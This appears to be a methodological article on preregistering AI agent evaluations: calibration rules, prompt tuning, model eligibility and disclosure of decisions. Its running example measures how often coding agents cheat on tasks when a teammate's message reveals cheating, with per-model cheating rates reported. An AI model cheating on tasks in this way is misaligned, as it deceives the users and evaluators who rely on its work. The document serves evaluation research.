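| All seven | 62.9% | +3.3 points | −7.1 points |
| DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, which were not close to 0% or 100% | 80.0% | +8.3 points | −16.1 points |
| DeepSeek and Qwen, the only two between 20% and 80% | 78.3% | +15.8 points | −19.2 points |

An acceptance range of 20% to 80% for each model would have made the cheating teammate's average effect almost five times as large, at 16 points. That figure is accurate for DeepSeek and Qwen. It would be misleading to report it as the effect on "AI agents" in general, because the range excludes the models whose cheating the message could not change or changed less.

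The bias is worse if the evaluator drops models after the confirmatory run because their behaviour did not change. Suppose two models never cheat without the message. With the message, one still never cheats and the other cheats 30% of the time. The average effect is 15 percentage points, but an evaluator who drops the model that didn't change will report 30. A rule based only on the baseline would either keep both models or drop both, because their baselines are the same.

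A model can stay in the design and still be left out of some statistics. The study's main regression compares agents of the same model on the same task, so models that always or never cheat add nothing to its estimates. A cheating teammate roughly doubled the odds of cheating (an odds ratio of 1.96), but that figure describes only the models whose behaviour varied. Readers need the cheating rate for each model to see which ones the figure leaves out.

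The models at the extremes provided information that the others could not. Both Claude models read the cheating teammate's message in more than 90% of cases, yet none of their 120 agents in that condition cheated. If the agents count as independent, zero in 120 again implies that the message leads fewer than about 2.5% of these agents to cheat on these tasks. The Claude models also mentioned the teammate's cheating to the user in 87% to 97% of their reports, compared with at most 20% for the other models. An evaluator who dropped the Claude models because their baseline was zero would have missed both results.

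Gemini 3.6 Flash, at the opposite extreme, cheated in all 60 runs with a silent teammate and in 59 of 60 with an honest one, although it read the message 96% of the time. The rate had plenty of room to fall, so this is good evidence that the honest message had little effect on Gemini. Gemini's results are much weaker evidence about the effect of a cheating teammate, whose message could not have raised a rate of 100%.

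The evaluator can get the benefits of both approaches by calibrating each model separately and running all of them. Based on the calibration runs, the frozen plan would list which models enter the test for an increase and which enter the test for a decrease. The write-up would include the average for the eligible models, the average for all models, and each model's own rates.

### When the confirmatory baseline misses the range

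A prompt can pass calibration and still produce a baseline outside the range in the confirmatory run. Suppose its true cheating rate is 25% on the development tasks, and problems vary as much as in the earlier example of two random sets. With six control runs on each of 20 new problems, the control rate would fall below 20% about 30% of the time. The plan should specify what to do in that case.

The evaluator should not keep discarding runs until the control rate is in range. That would select control groups whose cheating rates were high by chance, and reusing calibration runs has the same problem. If the true baseline is exactly 20% and the evaluator keeps only runs in which at least 24 of 120 control agents cheat, a message with no effect will seem to reduce cheating by nearly 3 percentage points on average.

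When no prompt meets the range, the evaluator should still carry out the planned analysis and interpret it in light of the baseline. A significant difference is still evidence of an effect, because missing the range doesn't make false positives more common as long as the test suits small counts. A nonsignificant result is less informative when the baseline is low. If the control rate turns out to be 8%, an experiment with 120 runs per condition has only a 43% chance of detecting a warning that cuts the odds of cheating to a third, compared with about 80% at the planned lower limit of 20%. The evaluator can then report which effect sizes the data rule out, but shouldn't conclude that the warning does nothing. Khurdi took a similar approach with AgentRelBench, reporting the figure for held-out models as underpowered when too few of them did damage.

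Qian's frozen decision rule builds this distinction into the verdict. The study passes if its main predictions hold. It is a "clean negative" if the instrument worked but the predictions failed by more than noise would explain. In all other cases the verdict is "CAP", and the write-up must state which check limited the conclusion and what would remove the limit. In the coding example, the evaluator would report a clean negative only if agents had read the message, the control rate had left room for a change, and the confidence interval excluded any effect large enough to matter.

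## How can outsiders tell whether a prompt was tuned in secret?

The evaluator in the coding example could try fifteen prompts, each with and without the teammate's message, before anyone else knew of the study. The 2,520 runs would cost about $60 at the price Ozer and Nti paid. The evaluator could then register the prompt with the largest increase in cheating and report the old runs as if they were new. If the message has no effect, this procedure has a 32% chance of producing a false increase, as calculated earlier. Readers cannot detect this from the registration, because its timestamp shows when the plan existed but not what the evaluator had already run.

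An evaluator can also mislead readers without faking anything. If they register the best of fifteen prompts and do new runs with it, readers who see only that prompt will probably assume it is typical.

### Is it worth registering an experiment that costs a dollar?

The economist John Horton and colleagues, quoted earlier, doubt that preregistration is good evidence against secret tuning. In Vaccaro's account of their argument, preregistration works for traditional experiments because high fixed costs discourage researchers from trying many versions. A researcher who has spent months on a trial with human participants has probably run it only once, so an earlier registration is good evidence that the hypothesis came first. If the experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, the researcher could have run it a hundred times before registering.

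Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, and compares the situation to meta-analysis. Researchers can reanalyse published studies endlessly at almost no cost, yet registries for planned reviews, such as PROSPERO, have wide support. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers can also read the published studies before registering a review, and wide support for a registry does not show that it prevents this.

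Vaccaro also cites evidence that preregistered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is consistent with registration reducing selective reporting, but researchers who register may have been more careful to begin with. Psychology experiments also usually involve human participants, which makes secret trial runs expensive.

Low cost therefore increases the need for a safeguard but makes registration a weaker one. Registration still helps evaluators who want to be honest, because once the plan is public, they cannot quietly drop a failed result, switch to another outcome or decide that the calibration runs count after all. It does little to stop someone who searches for a favorable prompt before registering. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, and the proposed template includes questions about how many prompts researchers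 tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Someone hiding a search would then have to make a false statement, which is riskier than leaving something out.

Low cost also makes it easier for readers to check a result themselves, but Vaccaro argues that publishing code for them to run is not enough, because it reproduces only the final version of an experiment. Vaccaro adds that few people will test alternatives, since reviewers have tight deadlines and other researchers face mounting costs. The point about cost fits poorly with the claim that each run costs pennies, since testing ten new wordings with 84 runs per condition would cost about $40 at Ozer and Nti's price. Lack of time and credit is probably the larger obstacle for short tasks, although long tasks on expensive models can cost far more.

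### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all prompts tried, with results | Lucky results and unusual prompts | Prompts the evaluator leaves off the list |
| Complete run logs | Differences between the reported and actual runs | Runs on another account or on private hardware |
| Published code | Programming errors, and results that don't follow from the stated method | Prompts the evaluator tried and dropped |
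| New runs by others with the same prompt | Lucky results | Unusual prompts |
| New runs by others with new wordings | Lucky results and unusual prompts | Whether the evaluator searched in secret |
| Review of the plan before data exist | Weak tests, and null results that would otherwise stay unpublished | Private trials before the review |

How readers should use a list of prompts depends on whether the reported result comes from the tuning runs or from new runs with the chosen prompt. Suppose the effect is 20 percentage points with 84 runs per condition, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. If the result comes from the tuning runs, a simple correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of prompts. With fifteen prompts it becomes 0.14, which is not significant. If the result comes from new runs, readers do not need this correction, but they do need the effect under each of the other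 prompts to tell whether the chosen one is unusual. The results support a general claim if all fifteen effects are between 15 and 25 points, but not if the other fourteen are near zero.

When disclosure is voluntary, an evaluator who reports trying forty prompts looks worse than one who tried forty and reports only one. Vaccaro therefore wants conferences and journals to have reviewers ask, for every study, how many configurations the researchers tested.

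Run logs let outsiders check the list, provided the evaluator doesn't choose which logs to keep. An auditor could also compare the number of reported runs with the provider's bill. That requires good records, which even candid researchers may lack. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of how coding agents manage their working memory, reports two estimates of its total cost, $213.52 and $235.99, that could not be reconciled. At Ozer and Nti's price, the difference would pay for over 900 runs. Both estimates use preset prices, so an actual bill would be more exact, but it would not include runs made through a second account or with an open model on the evaluator's own computer.

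Testing new wordings of a prompt can show how much a conclusion depends on the original, even when nobody has done anything wrong. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, tested whether search tools help models find the code that a bug report requires them to change. One registered hypothesis was that a model with 4 billion parameters and the tools would be no more than 5 percentage points behind a model with 32 billion and no tools. In a comparison of three prompts, the small model was 7.4 points behind with the main prompt, but 4.3 and 0.4 points behind with two paraphrases. A researcher who was free to choose the wording could have reported that the models were nearly equal. Bellam's plan required the result to hold under the alternative prompts too. The main test on 1,250 tasks also failed, so Bellam did not make the claim.

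Reviewers who see a plan before the data exist can ask for such a requirement. They could also write some of the wordings themselves after the evaluator has submitted the hypothesis and the tasks. The evaluator could not have tuned those wordings in advance, so a private search would be much less useful. In the coding example, six wordings from reviewers would need no more runs than six from the evaluator.

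### Registering a study for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues apply the same idea to the model. Their protocol has four steps:

1. The researcher develops the procedure on existing models, with as many trials as they like.
2. The researcher registers the complete procedure, including a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the release of the first eligible model.
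4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model.

Outsiders can check the main safeguard by comparing the registration date with the model's release date. If the model came out later, most researchers could not have tuned their prompt on it before registering. People with early access, such as the developer's staff, could have, so they would have to use another company's model or have someone else do the run.

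The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits such as a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and a maximum share of unusable answers. Researchers using their template also specify what happens if a company introduces a new family or withdraws an old one. Without such details, a researcher who disliked one model's result could argue that the model had never been eligible and wait for the next one.

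#### How well the protocol worked

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on the two labelling jobs described earlier, one with food diaries and one with peer reviews. On the next model, 17 of the 23 false results for the reviews disappeared (74%, 95% interval 54% to 88%), about the same share as for the diaries (73%).

In the diary job, a configuration that gave a false result on one model did so again on the next 27% of the time, compared with a rate of 24% across all valid combinations of model and configuration. Tuning on the old model therefore gave almost no advantage on the new one. In the review job, the figures were 26% and 12%, which suggests that tuning kept some of its advantage. Four of the six false results that carried over came from prompts containing ten reviews at once. Such a format can mislead several models in the same way, and waiting to test on a new model does not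 catch a quirk it shares with the old one.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from changing the model, because testing the old model on new diaries or reviews would have removed many lucky results too. Thomas and colleagues compare the next model with a remeasurement of the old one only for true effects, which they created by resampling the diaries. The two approaches detected these effects at similar rates, with overlapping confidence intervals at every effect size. This is reassuring about the protocol's ability to find real effects, but it does not show that the protocol removes more false ones than a new sample would.

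The researchers also followed their protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had given a false result on GPT-5.4, the last model released before the registration, six did not give one on Grok 4.20. Thomas and colleagues disclose that the registration did not list GPT-5.4 as a pilot model. Using it did not make the result look better, since with GPT-5.3, the model before it, none of the five false results would have carried over.

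Waiting for a new model without registering would offer little protection. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a false result in at least one of the eleven configurations, so a researcher who searched the configurations on those models would often have found a false result.

A researcher might also try to defeat the protocol by choosing the configuration most likely to carry over. Thomas and colleagues simulated two ways of doing this, picking the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model and picking the one that had worked on the most models so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of the false results. When they considered only one company's models, it blocked at least half, but these figures come from few cases.

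Someone can also get around the protocol by registering many configurations privately and publishing only the one that works. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. Neither measure would necessarily catch someone who uses several registries.

#### Waiting times and unsuitable models

A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for an eligible model, with a median of about 10, if models from any of four companies were eligible. With only one company, the average wait calculated from the same release dates would have been between four and seven weeks. The plan should also set a final date, in case no eligible model appears.

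The new model may not work with the old prompt. In the diary job, 36 of the 220 combinations of model and configuration gave no usable result, and two of the twenty models failed under every configuration. When a model fails, the protocol moves on to the next eligible one. Adjusting the prompt to suit the new model would let the researcher search through prompts again, so the registration must list any permitted repairs.

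Agent evaluations have a more serious difficulty because the model is what they study. In the diary job, models are used to measure something about people's diets, so a real effect should appear with any good model. In the coding example, models differ widely in how often they cheat. If a warning reduces cheating by gpt-5.6-luna and the next model released never cheats, the new run cannot show a decrease. That would not make the original finding false or suggest that the evaluator had tuned the prompt in secret.

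The evaluator can reduce this problem by allowing only later models from the same family and registering a baseline check that each new model must pass, such as the two-batch test in the calibration rule. The result then supports a claim about those models in the family that cheat some of the time. If the claim is only about gpt-5.6-luna, new tasks and wordings written by other people are a better test than a new model.

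### Records of what researchers had seen

Most studies go through several rounds of changes, so the label "preregistered" may apply to only some parts of a study. A useful record lists each decision along with the data the researchers had seen when they made it.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, provide such a table for a benchmark that tests whether agents keep an assigned identity, such as a name, an origin and a mission. Their table has 13 stages, of which these four show why the details matter:

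| Decision | What Zhao and Zhao had seen |
|---|---|
| Freezing the identities, questions and scoring rules | Earlier development results, but no answers to this version |
| Changing how agents receive their identity at startup | Answers to this version |
| Choosing GPT-6 Astra as the main judge | Astra's scores for half the answers, and scores from two other judges |
| Adding a comparison in which agents describe a project instead of themselves | The main results |

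Because of the startup change, Zhao and Zhao describe their main results as reruns of a frozen benchmark, and explicitly not as an untouched preregistered experiment. Readers can also estimate how much the late choice of judge might matter from the half of the answers that Claude Opus 5 also scored, where its average was 12.5 percentage points below Astra's.

The record is just as useful for prompts. The frozen prompt asked agents to describe who they are and where they come from. In a later test with eight identities, no answer to this prompt included all three of these items: the agent's name, its direct predecessor's name and the form of address for its collaborator. When Zhao and Zhao asked for the items explicitly, seven of eight answers included all three. So a researcher could report that agents usually leave out their identity or that they usually express it, depending on the prompt.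 Zhao and Zhao disclose that they designed the explicit prompt after seeing the main results, and they report the results from both prompts.

Bellam froze the hypotheses, tests and criteria in a tagged commit on 28 October 2026 and froze them again on 31 October, before drawing the 500 test tasks. On 1 November, while the main runs were in progress, Bellam added four secondary analyses in an amendment. Bellam registered the study on OSF on 3 November, after the main runs had finished, and reports having read none of the confirmatory output by then.

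The OSF date therefore shows that the plan existed by 3 November, but not that it came before the runs. For that, readers have to rely on the commits and Bellam's account. Registering on 28 October and filing the later changes as amendments would have removed most of this uncertainty. The study's size gives some reassurance, since secretly rehearsing all 170,500 runs would be much harder than rehearsing a few hundred, but a smaller private trial could still have revealed the likely results. Bellam also labels each result as preregistered, secondary, explanatory or post hoc, so readers don't have to infer from the dates which results the original plan covered.

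*Measure Before You Manage* openly documents the history of its protocol. The original plan, dated 14 August, named the main outcome and separated calibration tasks from held-out ones. Four amendments followed on 27 and 28 August. According to this history, one was shaped by evidence from trial runs, and two others, labeled as not preregistered, were responses to failed runs. An important gap is that the dates come from the project's own documents.

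The study's new method for shortening what an agent keeps in memory uses more than twenty hand-set numbers, such as how quickly each kind of information loses priority. The researchers have no complete record of the settings they tried, so readers cannot tell how many attempts they made before choosing the final ones.

The held-out tasks partly make up for this. On the 15 calibration tasks, agents using the method repeated 1.6 fewer tool calls per task than agents whose memory dropped the oldest items. On eight held-out tasks the difference was 0.5, and it was zero for six of the eight. The researchers therefore do not claim that the method works better in general. Eight tasks are too few to rule out a general benefit, but readers can weigh the held-out result without knowing how many settings were tried first.

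In the coding example, the most important thing to record about each decision is whether the evaluator had seen results with the teammate's message. An entry might read, "We revised the prompt on 3 March after seeing 20 control runs and no runs with the message." If that is true, the revision could not have selected for the effect, which readers couldn't work out from the date alone. Writing the entry on the day also helps honest evaluators, who may not remember months later which results they saw first.

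### Registering before or after the pilot

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers finish most of their piloting before they register and disclose it in the registration, although the template also allows a staged plan with rules for later changes. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is a protocol for AI evaluations in general that places registration before the pilots. Researchers register at the end of the project plan phase and run their pilots in the data collection phase. If a pilot reveals a problem, they adjust the protocol and document every change. At the end, they complete the registration with a final report that explains all deviations from the plan.

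Registering a prompt before the pilot makes tuning easier to see, because readers can notice if the evaluator later uses a different prompt and ask why. If the evaluator registers after the pilot, readers depend on the evaluator's account of everything that came before. But early registration does not prevent a private search beforehand, and an evaluator who expects to change the prompt may register only a vague plan.

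The six-phase outline doesn't limit how many prompts the evaluator may try in a pilot or specify whether they may compare conditions while choosing a prompt. It also doesn't require the evaluator to use separate tasks for the pilot or to freeze the plan again after revising it based on the pilot. In the analysis phase, researchers first look for unexpected patterns in the data and may then adjust the analysis plan. That is reasonable for finding errors, but any hypothesis test they change at this point is exploratory, even if they document the change well.

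An evaluator can fill most of these gaps by registering twice. The first registration, before any calibration run, contains the calibration rule and the candidate prompts. The second, before the confirmatory run, contains the accepted prompt, the results of all calibration runs and the final analysis plan. Outsiders can then check whether the accepted prompt was on the original list and whether it was the first to pass. They still have to trust the evaluator about anything that happened before the first registration, unless someone else wrote the candidate prompts or the model did not exist at that point.
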